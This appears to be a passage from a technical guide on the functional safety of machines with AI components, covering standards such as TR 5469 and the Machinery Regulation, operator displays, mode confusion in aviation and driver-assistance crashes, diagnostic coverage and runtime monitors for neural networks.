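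### Why learned components fit badly

Engineers can measure how quickly brake valves wear out by observing many identical valves. A neural network's error rate depends on how often it receives images it cannot handle, rather than on wear.

Standards have had to adapt to this kind of problem before. According to TR 5469, functional safety originally dealt with random hardware failures, and its focus shifted to systematic failures, which result from design mistakes, when software took over safety functions. A program with a mistake fails every time the same situation occurs, until someone corrects it, so the remedy is careful development and review.

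Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* that engineers can no longer treat all software failures in this way. The four work for KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, and BAuA, the federal institute for occupational safety. They consider the old assumption untenable for most machine learning methods. A system that learns during operation may adopt a strategy that nobody programmed and does not match the developers' goal.

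This argument is strongest for systems that keep learning. If the manufacturer freezes the AI component before sale, the same picture normally produces the same output every time. Its errors are therefore still systematic in the strict sense, and only look random because the pictures vary. They are hard to find because the network is too complex to inspect. Mattiuzzo and colleagues note that developers have often been unable to explain such a system's behaviour satisfactorily, even after the event.

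A tester also cannot check every possible input. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most are noise, but nobody can list the ones that show a person, so the training data are always a small sample.

The error rate can also change after sale without any part failing. TR 5469 gives the example of a replacement sensor with a slightly different voltage, whose data no longer resemble the training data. Changing seasons can have the same effect. In another example, an AI component determines how close an operator may safely come to a machine. If someone later speeds up the machine, the distances the component learned are too short, even though the sensor and the network work as before.

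A second channel is the classic remedy for unreliable hardware, but it helps little if both channels run the same network, because both will miss the same kneeling worker. Two different networks may do better, but they may still miss the same things if their developers used similar pictures. Hauke and colleagues say that even for conventional parts, there is no simple, general rule for grading subsystems connected in parallel. The manufacturer usually has to assess the whole arrangement again.

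### What testing alone can show

If reviewers cannot inspect the reasoning, the obvious alternative is to run the machine and count its errors. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous failures occur less than 10⁻⁶ times per hour takes

3 / 10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours

without a single one. That would only just reach PL d. One machine running day and night would need 342 years. A machine that works 1,600 hours a year would need 1,875 years, so the manufacturer could run 1,875 machines for one year instead. PL e would take ten times as long.

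Testing alone can feasibly demonstrate the lower levels. PL a requires a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour, which takes 30,000 hours of testing, or 19 machines for a year. But the risk graph starts at PL c for serious injuries, and PL c takes a million hours, or 625 machines for a year. Testing alone is therefore practical mainly where an error would cause slight injuries, but manufacturers want person detection on excavators to prevent deaths.

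The excavator's trial results show how large the gap is. The system missed nobody in 3,000 trials, which supports a miss rate of at most 0.1 per cent. With 40 people in an eight-hour day, it encounters five people an hour. If every miss counts as a dangerous failure, the trials support a rate of at most

5 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻³ per hour.

This is 50 times the upper limit for PL a. The true rate may be much lower, but the manufacturer would need 15 million independent encounters without a miss to show in the same way that it is below 10⁻⁶.

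These figures assume that testing is the only evidence. Manufacturers rarely need that much testing for conventional parts, because they can combine measured failure rates with an analysis of how the parts work together. AI components have no equally accepted analysis, so proving their safety depends much more on testing.

### Where an AI component may affect safety

Mattiuzzo and colleagues sort machines by what the AI component can do to people. They had in mind the Machinery Directive, the predecessor of the Machinery Regulation.

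In case 0, the machine's design keeps the AI component's decisions from affecting safety. One example is a robot that stacks parts of varying sizes on a pallet and uses machine learning to find better loading patterns. Conventional functions enforce limits on dimensions and weight whatever the pattern. Another example is a laser cutter that lifts finished parts out of a metal sheet with 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins. If a part sticks, the machine tries other ways of freeing it that machine learning has optimised. Guards keep people away from the table.

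In case 1, an AI component affects safety, but engineers can assess it with proven methods. In an aluminium die-casting plant, sensors measure pressure and temperature, and the control system shuts the plant down if either leaves the safe range. A decision tree, which is a learned sequence of simple comparisons, looks for faults in the sensors, network and hardware and triggers a safe stop when it finds one. Because of this extra check, the plant needs fewer duplicate parts for the same level of safety. The tree's developers can interpret it, and it does not learn during operation.

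The die-casting plant shows that AI can contribute to a safety function, but the example does not help much with person detection, because a few pressure and temperature readings are far simpler than a camera picture. Mattiuzzo and colleagues and TR 5469 both point out that even decision trees can become too complex to understand in real applications. Such a tree would no longer belong in case 1.

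Case 2 covers safety-related decisions that also depend on a component engineers cannot yet assess. The machine is permissible if the rest of it can keep the risk acceptable (case 2a), and not permissible otherwise (case 2b).

Two almost identical driverless transport vehicles show the difference. Both work in a marked area that people can enter freely, and both use machine learning to improve their routes. In the permissible version, protective sensors and a conventionally programmed speed control prevent collisions. These safeguards have to meet much higher requirements than those on a vehicle that stays in fixed lanes, because this vehicle may drive anywhere in the area. But engineers can assess them with proven methods, and a poor choice of route only wastes time.

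In the version that is not permissible, machine learning also adjusts the speed and keeps doing so during operation. Speed determines whether the protective sensors detect a person early enough. Suppose they cover 1.5 metres ahead and the brakes slow the vehicle by 1 metre per second every second. Ignoring reaction time, the vehicle needs 0.5 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, but 2 metres from 2 metres per second. If the AI component set the higher speed, the vehicle could hit someone even if the sensors worked perfectly. Mattiuzzo and colleagues object to this version because nobody can assess its risk with proven methods. They do not argue that it must be more dangerous.

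They also place a large machine tool in case 2a. Guards and conventional sensors already protect people sufficiently, and a continuously learning AI component sounds a warning when someone enters the danger zone. The example leaves out the possibility that operators come to rely on the warning.

### How an AI component can overload a safeguard

An AI component can also increase the risk without changing a safety function, by raising the function's demand rate, which is how often it has to act. Mattiuzzo and colleagues require the risk assessment for the palletising robot to include demand rates that the learned loading patterns cannot exceed.

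Suppose the weight limiter fails to act once in 10,000 demands and the designers expect one demand a day. An overload will then get through about once every 27 years. If the robot learns that stacking close to the limit saves time, it may trigger the limiter 100 times a day. An overload will then get through about once every 100 days, even though the limiter is just as reliable as before.

The same applies to the guards around the laser cutter. Whenever a part stays stuck, a worker may open a guard to clear it. A retrieval strategy that is faster on average but leaves more blockages would therefore trigger the guard's safety function more often than the designers assumed.

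More frequent demands on a safety function can also undermine the calculation of its Performance Level. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules in the standard's 2015 edition. One common design, with a single channel and automatic tests, needed at least 100 tests per demand, or 25 if the designer raised the failure rate in the calculation by 10 per cent. If an AI component made demands ten times as frequent, a function with 100 tests per demand would have only ten. The 2023 edition changed the rules for this design, but the designer still has to know how often the function will need to act.

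A manufacturer can limit the demand rate with a conventional counter that switches the robot back to a fixed loading pattern after too many demands. Recording demands during operation also makes sense, since a rising number may be the first sign that the AI component has drifted towards the limits.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 separates two questions that the four cases combine: what the AI technology does in the machine, and how well engineers can assess it. It answers the first with six usage levels:

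| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works in a safety-related system and can make decisions for its function automatically |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system but cannot make such decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps only during development, but the function developed with it can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Helps only during development, and the function cannot make decisions automatically |
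| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly, for example by changing its demand rate |
| D | Is not part of a safety function and, because of sufficient separation, cannot affect one |

Three classes describe how well engineers can assess the technology. In class I, existing functional safety standards are sufficient. In class II, they are not sufficient on their own, but additional methods can cover what they miss. In class III, no suitable methods are known. One component can contain elements from different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may belong in class I, while the trained network belongs in class II or III.

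The usage level and technology class together determine what a manufacturer can do. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, and the technology may keep learning in operation. At all other levels, learning has to finish before the machine goes into use. At those levels, class II technology needs extra requirements suited to its usage level, and according to the report, no appropriate set of requirements is known for class III.

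The palletising robot would fit level D if conventional functions keep the demand rate within its limit, and level C otherwise. The vehicle with the learned speed control would fit level A1 and probably class III, so it is unacceptable under both schemes. The schemes seem to differ on the machine tool's warning system. The system closely matches the description of level C, which includes technology that provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. But TR 5469 does not provide for learning during operation at that level, whereas Mattiuzzo and colleagues accept it.

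Whether a person-detection network belongs in class II or class III matters a great deal. The class depends partly on the state of research, because the same network can move from class III to class II once somebody develops suitable methods. For class II, TR 5469 suggests looking separately at how developers collect the data, how the system learns from it and how it turns new inputs into outputs. At each stage, developers define the properties they want, choose methods for achieving them and set criteria for accepting the result. These criteria must then form part of an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

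TR 5469 is informative and presents its classification as an example. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. The first part became an official project in May 2024, according to the standards catalogue Genorma. DIN says manufacturers are to use that part together with the existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace ISO 13849-1. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance. The series also covers AI that helps to design or verify safety functions. A manufacturer may use such AI heavily without putting any of it into the machine.

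### Keeping AI out or admitting it with new evidence

DGUV Test's position in 2021 was to keep AI out of protective functions as long as conventional technology could do the job. Some functional safety standards go further and explicitly forbid AI, according to TR 5469. The argument for keeping AI out is that safety functions have to be highly reliable, and there is no generally accepted way to check that a complex AI component is. Until there is, a manufacturer can use AI to make the machine work better and leave protection to parts that engineers can assess, as in the permissible transport vehicle.

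The alternative is to admit AI on the basis of a structured argument that combines strong circumstantial evidence from many sources. For an AI component, these might include the specification, the data, the tests, monitoring during operation and the design of the interface. Mattiuzzo and colleagues point to nuclear technology and aerospace, where developers have long used such arguments for systems too complex to prove safe outright. They saw the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI as a step in this direction.

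Mattiuzzo and colleagues are concerned that this approach judges safety mainly by the development process and less by properties that someone can verify on the finished product. A developer could follow every step and still produce a detector that misses kneeling workers. They therefore want proof that the criteria are complete and reliable before rules depend on them. For the vehicle with the learned speed control, they say developers would need a recognised development method and a way to check the algorithm's reliability. The safety function would have to reach its required level with the AI component included. After every learning step, a check would have to confirm that the vehicle still respects the limits in the risk assessment.

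Excluding AI may also make a machine less safe. A conventional distance sensor can detect that something is behind an excavator, but not whether it is a person or a heap of gravel. On a crowded site, it might stop the machine so often that operators would switch it off. If no conventional sensor is suitable, the driver is left with mirrors, a camera picture and perhaps a warning tone. Automatic braking that sometimes fails may be safer than that, provided the driver keeps looking. DGUV Test's class C allows for such a brake.

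That solution works only while a driver is in the cab. A driverless excavator needs protection that works without human help, so its manufacturer has to find a conventional safeguard, keep people away from the machine or prove that the AI component is reliable enough. The Machinery Regulation allows such proof, with third-party assessment for certain self-evolving safety components. The two positions are therefore closer than they appear, since both require the safety function to reach its Performance Level. They differ over whether a structured argument can substitute for millions of test hours that nobody can run. For PL d and e, the case for relying on such an argument remains weak while there is no agreed way to judge its quality.

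Anyone buying a protective device with an AI component should check what its Performance Level (PL) covers. If the failure rate includes only hardware faults, a device with PL d could still regularly fail to detect people. The level might also apply only to a conventional sensor that works alongside the AI component. If the manufacturer claims the level for recognizing people, the buyer can ask what evidence supports the claimed failure rate beyond what the trials show.

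## Showing the operator what the system is doing

The operator has to know whether a safeguard is on, because even one with a well-proven Performance Level protects nobody while it is off. DGUV Test requires the machine to display its functional status but does not list what that status includes. At a minimum, an operator needs to distinguish six states: off, ready, active, degraded, faulty and about to hand over. The display should also show what the machine will do next, because an operator who knows only that the machine is active cannot tell whether it is about to reverse.

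### A state table for one machine

Suppose a wheel loader can carry gravel from a heap to a hopper automatically while an operator sits in the cab. The operator can also drive it by hand. The manufacturer of this invented machine might define its states like this:

| State | What it means | Signal in the cab | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | The operator is driving | White text: "MANUAL" | Drives and watches the surroundings |
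| Ready | The operator is driving, but automatic mode is available | White text: "MANUAL – auto available" | Keeps driving, or presses the start button |
| Active | The loader is driving itself | Green bar: "AUTO – next: reverse to heap" | Watches the work area, ready to take over |
| Degraded | The loader is driving itself at half speed because a camera is dirty | Amber bar: "AUTO – half speed, rear camera dirty" | Watches the rear and cleans the camera at the next stop |
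| About to hand over | Automatic mode will end in 10 seconds | Flashing amber bar, repeated tone, countdown and reason | Takes the controls |
| Faulty | The loader has stopped and automatic mode is unavailable | Red bar, tone and name of the fault | Follows the instructions for that fault |

"Off" needs its own signal because a blank screen could also mean the screen has failed. "Off" and "ready" both begin with "MANUAL" because the operator has the same job in both. The green bar means only that the loader is driving itself, and the operator's manual should warn operators not to read it as a sign that nobody is in the way.

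The display gives the cause of each loss of capability because the remedy depends on the cause. An operator can wipe a dirty lens but has to call a technician for a broken camera.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers parts of functional status in several sections of Annex III, but has no single clause on it. Under section 1.2.2, the manufacturer must fit the indicators needed for safe operation, and the operator must be able to read them from the control position. Where one control can trigger several different actions, the machine must clearly display the action it will perform and, if necessary, wait for the operator to confirm it.

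Section 1.2.5 applies to machines whose modes need different protective measures or working procedures. These machines need a selector that locks in each position, and each position must be clearly identifiable and correspond to a single mode. Instead of a selector, the manufacturer may use another method, such as a login, to restrict certain functions to certain groups of operators.

The section deals with modes that people select, but an automated machine may also leave a mode by itself. If the loader hands over control because of fog, its selector still points to "AUTO". The selector shows only what the operator chose, so the manufacturer needs to provide a separate display that shows what the machine is doing.

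Section 1.7.1.2 requires warning devices to be unambiguous and easy to perceive, and the operator must be able to check at all times whether they work. If a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give a warning sound or light. Under section 1.1.9, the machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily accessible at all times. An operator whose instruction card refers to version 4.2 can then check whether the card still applies.

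The most demanding clause is section 1.1.6(g), which covers machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". On the loader, the message "next: reverse to heap" gives the action, and "waiting: person near hopper" gives the reason. The clause sets no lead time, but a message that appears as the loader starts to reverse is too late to be much use.

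All this must comply with section 1.7.1.1, which forbids overloading the operator with information. The loader's display therefore shows one state, one next action and at most one reason.

### Mode confusion

An operator who is mistaken about which mode the machine is in may do something that would be right in the imagined mode but is dangerous in the actual one. Researchers call this mode confusion, and much of the early work on it concerned airline pilots. In work for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) examined pilots' experiences with the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along a programmed route, and ran an experiment on how well pilots understood it.

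Two years later, Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that flexible automation gives the person supervising it more mental work. That person has to choose the right mode, know more about how the system works, and keep track of which mode is on and what the automation is doing in it. Designers who add modes without supporting this work create new kinds of error. Pilots describing such incidents asked what the automation was doing, what it would do next and why. Their questions are close to the ones behind section 1.1.6(g).

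An Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people. The crew used the same knob to set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, and the two modes could look much alike. An entry of "33" meant 3.3 degrees in one mode and 3,300 feet per minute in the other, and the second setting was about four times as fast as the approach required. Investigators could not prove that the crew had confused the modes, but they considered it a likely explanation. The rule in section 1.2.2 about controls with several actions addresses this kind of hazard.

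Mode confusion also occurs in cars with several levels of automation. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) observed 16 drivers for about 45 minutes each on a public highway in Gothenburg. The car had a manual mode, a supervised mode in which drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and an unsupervised mode in which they could let go and do something else. In the unsupervised mode, a person hidden in the back seat drove the car.

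Although the researchers had explained the modes beforehand, five drivers took their hands off the wheel in the supervised mode. Some may have been testing the system or have misunderstood the instructions, so these may not all have been cases of mode confusion. Three drivers accidentally switched off the supervised mode with a pedal, six times in all, and did not understand why it had gone off. Another three were unsure which mode they were in after the unsupervised mode ended. Two of them had expected the car to return to the supervised mode, but it had gone straight to manual, so they had to do more of the driving than they thought.

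The car's displays indicated the mode throughout. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier road study by Wilson and colleagues in which drivers often noticed a mode change from the car's speed rather than the display. Drivers even missed an accidental switch-off that came with a sound. Adding another signal may therefore achieve less than removing a mode or making mode changes more predictable. For the loader, every handover could end in manual mode, whatever mode was on before.

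The Gothenburg study had only 16 drivers, so it cannot show how common these errors are. All three cases of confusion after a handover occurred at a driver's first handover, so practice may prevent some of this confusion, but it may not help drivers who never learn why the mode changed.

### The BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise, Ford's system for steering and controlling speed under the driver's supervision, seems likely to cause mode confusion. It has a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways and a hands-required mode for other roads with suitable lane markings. If the driver accelerates above 80 mph in the hands-free mode, the car switches to the hands-required mode. The instrument panel shows a different icon for each mode.

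*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines two crashes from early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The investigators concluded that distraction and overreliance on the automation kept the drivers from responding, as did alcohol in Philadelphia. They did not cite mode confusion, and they ruled out unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities.

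Data from earlier in the San Antonio trip suggest that the mode display worked. Twice the car changed from hands-free to hands-required mode and showed an alert, and both times the driver had his hands on the wheel within two seconds. He knew which mode was on, but in the last half-minute before the crash he looked away from the road for a total of 14 to 20 seconds, apparently at the navigation screen.

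The car alerted him twice in that half-minute, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away continuously for at least five seconds. But it did not add up shorter glances away, and a 0.2-second look at the road restarted its count. In the final five seconds he looked at the road three times, for one second altogether, and the monitoring system rated him attentive. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, expects a system to detect when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road, longer than any of his last three, resets that count.

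Operators may also not be shown the state of the automation itself. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit because at high speed the sensors may mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles, and sudden braking for no reason endangers traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention the limit, and the NTSB describes no indicator for it.

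In the terms of the loader's table, a car that passes 65 mph enters a degraded state, and the driver gets no signal. This state would be easy to display because it depends only on speed. An indicator might not have helped much for two drivers who were not watching the road, but it would show an attentive driver that the cruise control will not brake for a stopped car ahead.

### Displaying intentions and confidence

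Some experiments give people more than the mode, such as the machine's intentions or its confidence. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo et al., 2015) tested spoken messages on 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Messages that described only the action, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. People preferred messages that gave the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with them. People who heard both drove most safely but felt more negative about the car. These results support the "why" in section 1.1.6(g) and suggest that operators may dislike a display that makes them safer.

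Confidence displays have shown benefits too. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (2013), Helldin and colleagues had 59 drivers supervise an automated car in simulated snow. Drivers who saw a continuous indication of how well the car could cope trusted it less than the other drivers did and took over faster when necessary, even though they spent more time looking away from the road.

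They could safely look away because the display reliably reflected the simulated conditions. An AI component on a building site can be highly confident and wrong, and an operator who watches the display instead of the site then gets no warning. Workload is another drawback. Kunze and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, found that a visual display of uncertainty in a simulator led to safer takeovers but increased the drivers' workload and interfered with their other task.

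In the largest of these studies, *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding*, Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,080 people with experience of supervised automation one of 45 versions of an instrument panel. Most changes to the display, including different ways of drawing the lanes, the steering wheel and the car in front, had no significant effect on whether respondents understood who was controlling the speed and steering. Their answers varied widely, and no version changed how much they trusted the car.

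Showing the driver's duty on the panel did help. When the panel did not mention hands, 82.5 per cent of respondents knew that they had to keep them on the wheel. An icon of hands on a wheel raised this to 87.8 per cent, and an icon with the words "Keep hands on steering wheel" raised it to 94.4 per cent, cutting the share who got it wrong by about two-thirds. All respondents had read this rule in the introduction a few minutes earlier, so the roughly one in six who got it wrong without a reminder had missed it, forgotten it or been misled by the panel.

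The survey used still pictures, so it shows what people understand from a panel but not whether they look at it while driving. Its results still support using plain text about the operator's task rather than more elaborate graphics. On the loader, "Watch the rear" may be more useful than a detailed drawing of the camera's coverage.

A manufacturer should test a display by measuring how quickly and correctly operators react to each state it shows, because operators' own judgements of how well it keeps them informed are unreliable. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and their readiness to respond. They recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually.

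### The Boeing 737 MAX alert that did not work

A well-designed signal doesn't help the operator if it never appears. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing specified that every aircraft should show an "AOA DISAGREE" alert when the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. However, the supplier's software linked the alert to an optional angle-of-attack indicator, so it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought that option, about a fifth of the fleet.

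Boeing said in May 2019 that its engineers had discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. Boeing concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later software update. It informed airlines and the US aviation authority only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018.

The sensors on the Lion Air aircraft disagreed by about 21 degrees, but no alert appeared. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the contributing factors. They noted that the sensors had also disagreed on the previous flight, when an alert could have led the crew to report the problem and mechanics to find the faulty sensor. An alert would not by itself have stopped the automatic trim commands that pushed the nose down on the final flight.

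The missing alert went unnoticed in normal service, as a failed warning tone would. A button that lights the warning lamp would not reveal such a defect because it tests only the lamp, so the test has to start at the sensor. For example, a manufacturer can feed in two conflicting readings, check that the alert appears, and repeat the test for every combination of options it sells. On an excavator with person detection, a colleague can step behind the stationary machine at the start of a shift while the driver listens for the tone.

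### Errors that look like normal operation

Even a display that works perfectly can show only what the machine has measured or worked out. In the Philadelphia crash, a display of everything the car logged in the last seconds would have looked normal until it was too late to react. The log recorded that the hands-free mode was on, automatic emergency braking was available, the camera was working normally, no warnings were active and the forward camera had detected no hazard. The combined camera and radar data first showed a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5.

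The monitoring system also rated the driver as attentive with very high confidence. Its last photograph shows her facing forward with a dark object, probably a phone, in her hand above the steering wheel. When the NTSB recreated the situation with another driver, the system classified every look at a phone in that position as a look through the windscreen. A confidence display based on this assessment would have given false reassurance.

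A green light means that the machine has found no problem. Suppose 10,000 people walk behind an excavator and its detector misses 100 of them. A self-check turns the light amber for 60 of those 100 and, wrongly, for 198 (2 per cent) of the 9,900 people the detector recognises. The light stays green for the other 9,742 people, including 40 whom the detector missed. The chance that the detector has missed someone is therefore about 0.4 per cent when the light is green, compared with 1 per cent overall.

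As with the warning tone, the benefit disappears if the driver relaxes too much. Assume again that the driver normally overlooks one person in 100, independently of the detector. Without the light, both would miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. With it, the driver might look harder at amber and overlook only one person in 500, so amber would account for 60 × 0.002 = 0.12 cases in which both miss someone. If *g* is the share of people the driver overlooks at green, the light helps only as long as

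0.12 + 40 × *g* < 1,

which means that *g* must stay below 2.2 per cent.

The wording can discourage some of this relaxation. "Detection on" describes the state of the machine, while "Area clear" implies that the yard is clear, which the machine cannot guarantee. DGUV Test's rule against suggesting safety that does not exist supports using "Detection on".

A manufacturer can also show what the detector has recognised, for example by drawing a frame around each person in the camera picture. If a worker kneels behind the excavator and appears without a frame, the driver can notice an error that the machine has not detected. But this works only if the driver keeps checking the picture for people without frames, and under section 1.1.6, manufacturers are to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration.

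## Detecting faults and wrong outputs during operation

A status display can warn the operator only about problems the machine has detected. Manufacturers have decades of experience with controls that detect their own broken parts, but such controls find almost none of the errors an AI component makes while every part is working. To catch those errors, a manufacturer can add a runtime monitor, which checks the component's inputs or outputs during operation. The monitors researchers have tested so far miss many errors, raise many false alarms, or both.

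### Self-monitoring in conventional controls

Suppose a machine tool's shaft has to turn slowly while someone sets up the machine. An encoder, a sensor on the shaft, measures the speed. If the encoder sticks at a low reading, the control system may let the shaft turn too fast. A common remedy is to add a second encoder and a second processor. The two processors exchange readings many times a second and stop the machine if the readings differ too much. This cross-comparison doesn't need to establish which reading is wrong.

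A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible. A heavy shaft cannot drop from full speed to a standstill within a millisecond, so a reading that shows this points to a fault in the encoder or its wiring. In DGUV Test's encoder example, a periodic test finds a fault only when the next test is due, while a plausibility check during operation finds it as it occurs.

Cross-comparison fails if heat, dirt or a power surge makes both channels wrong at once. According to IFA's (2017) guide to the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, the standard addresses this with a scored checklist of eight countermeasures. The manufacturer needs at least 65 points out of 100. Using different technologies or physical principles for the channels earns 20 points, for example, and separating the signal paths earns 15. The scoring is coarse, but the requirement is justified because the second channel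 loses almost all its benefit if one channel shares even 10 per cent of its dangerous failures with the other.

DGUV Test's Principle 7 also requires the part of the system that makes safety decisions to distinguish random component failures from system faults, because replacing an encoder does not solve the problem if the program misreads its signal.

### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the machine's tests detect. Let λ_DD be the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect and λ_DU the rate of those they do not detect. Then

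DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU).

Take an invented braking function with three parts:

| Part | Dangerous failures per hour | Share detected | Undetected failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed sensor | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99% | 0.05 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Controller | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 90% | 0.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Brake valve | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 76.5% | 2.35 × 10⁻⁷ |

A perfect test of the sensor would raise total coverage only to 77 per cent, because the untested valve causes most of the undetected failures. A test that finds 90 per cent of the valve's failures would instead raise it to 94.5 per cent. The standard classes coverage as low from 60 per cent, medium from 90 and high from 99. Its simplified method uses the lower limit of each class, so 76.5 per cent counts as 60.

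The machine also has to run each test often enough and reach a safe state in time when a test fails. In a two-channel system, the test must detect a failure in one channel before the other fails too. For electric drives whose tests would interrupt the work, IFA cites minimum frequencies from once a year for some PL d designs to once a day for the strictest design at PL e. It warns that testing less often may create a false sense of safety. It also prefers automatic tests, since people under work pressure often skip manual ones.

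### When nothing is broken

A performance insufficiency, meaning a wrong output when nothing is broken, can start in the sensor. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives the examples of lens flare that distorts a camera image and manhole covers that cause false radar reflections.

An excavator's control system can detect a broken camera because pictures stop arriving or fail a simple check. If the neural network that detects people misses a kneeling worker, it outputs an empty list, as it would for an empty yard. This list has the right format, arrives on time and passes every hardware test.

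Feeding the network a stored picture of a person once a minute would let the control system detect a fault if the network failed to report that person. It would not reveal the mistakes of a working network. A network whose weights are fixed gives the same answer to the same picture, so a working one would pass every time, even if it often missed people who kneel.

Diagnostic coverage leaves such errors out of both parts of the fraction. Suppose the excavator's hardware fails dangerously 10⁻⁶ times per hour and self-tests detect 99 per cent of those failures. Suppose also that the network misses people at the highest rate compatible with its 3,000 clean trials, 5 × 10⁻³ per hour, and that no test detects any of these misses. The share of all dangerous events that the machine detects is then

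0.99 × 10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 5 × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.0002,

or 0.02 per cent. A data sheet could still truthfully state a diagnostic coverage of 99 per cent.

### How runtime monitors work

A runtime monitor computes a score from the AI component's inputs, internal state or outputs and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. The main types of monitor use different data, so they can find different errors.

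Image-quality checks assess only the picture. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one that measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges and entropy, a measure of how varied the picture is. They computed these four values for every training picture and marked the most extreme values as out of range. During operation, the monitor rejects any picture with at least one value out of range. It can detect glare, blur or a dirty lens, but not that the network has missed a kneeling worker in good light, because all four values are in range.

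Detectors of unfamiliar inputs usually examine the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. One method stores these numbers for many training pictures, then measures how far a new picture's numbers are from the nearest stored ones and triggers an alarm if the distance is large. However, as the National Academies explain, a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. If a new object differs from the training examples in some other way, its numbers may still resemble theirs, and the monitor will not trigger an alarm.

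Uncertainty estimates are meant to show how much to trust an answer. The simplest is the confidence score that the network attaches to each detection. Another method, which takes more computation, runs several separately trained networks on the same picture and raises an alarm if their answers differ widely. Confidence scores do little to reveal missed people, since a network that has found nobody may have no detection to score. Separately trained networks can also make the same mistake, which comparing their answers would not reveal.

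Checks of consistency over time compare successive outputs to find implausible changes. A person who disappears from the middle of the yard between two pictures has probably not left it, and an object should not change from a vehicle into a bicycle. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes such changes in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, labelled a pedestrian pushing a bicycle alternately as "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" over several seconds, so the car's software never determined her path. A consistency check could have flagged those changes, but it would not have helped if the sensors had missed her from the start.

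A different type of sensor can detect a person the camera system missed. The monitor might compare the network's list of people with radar echoes and raise an alarm when the radar detects an object where the network lists no one. But the object may be a heap of gravel, and rain or dust may affect both sensors. The second sensor must also feed the monitor directly because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, a monitor that relies on the main system's list of objects will miss any pedestrian who isn't on that list.

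Bloomfield and Rushby warn against multiplying two sensors' error rates to estimate how often both fail. If a camera system and a radar each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. If the radar also misses 5 per cent of the people the camera system misses, both miss the same person once in 20,000 cases, or 50 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove independence, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They still consider different sensors useful as one layer of protection among several.

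### What the monitors caught in tests

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures of an aircraft's approach. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range for a normal landing. The second checked image quality. The third compared values inside the network with those from correct detections in training. The network was wrong on about 20 per cent of the 2,212 synthetic test pictures, counting those where it marked the runway too imprecisely.

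Dario and colleagues report their results as shares of all pictures. Converted into shares of the wrong and the correct outputs, they look like this:

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image quality | 20% | 19% |
| Internal numbers | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected pictures at random would have the same percentage in both columns. The image quality check comes close to that, so on normal pictures it found hardly any more errors than random rejection would. Only the monitor of internal numbers clearly separated wrong outputs from correct ones, but it still missed four out of five errors.

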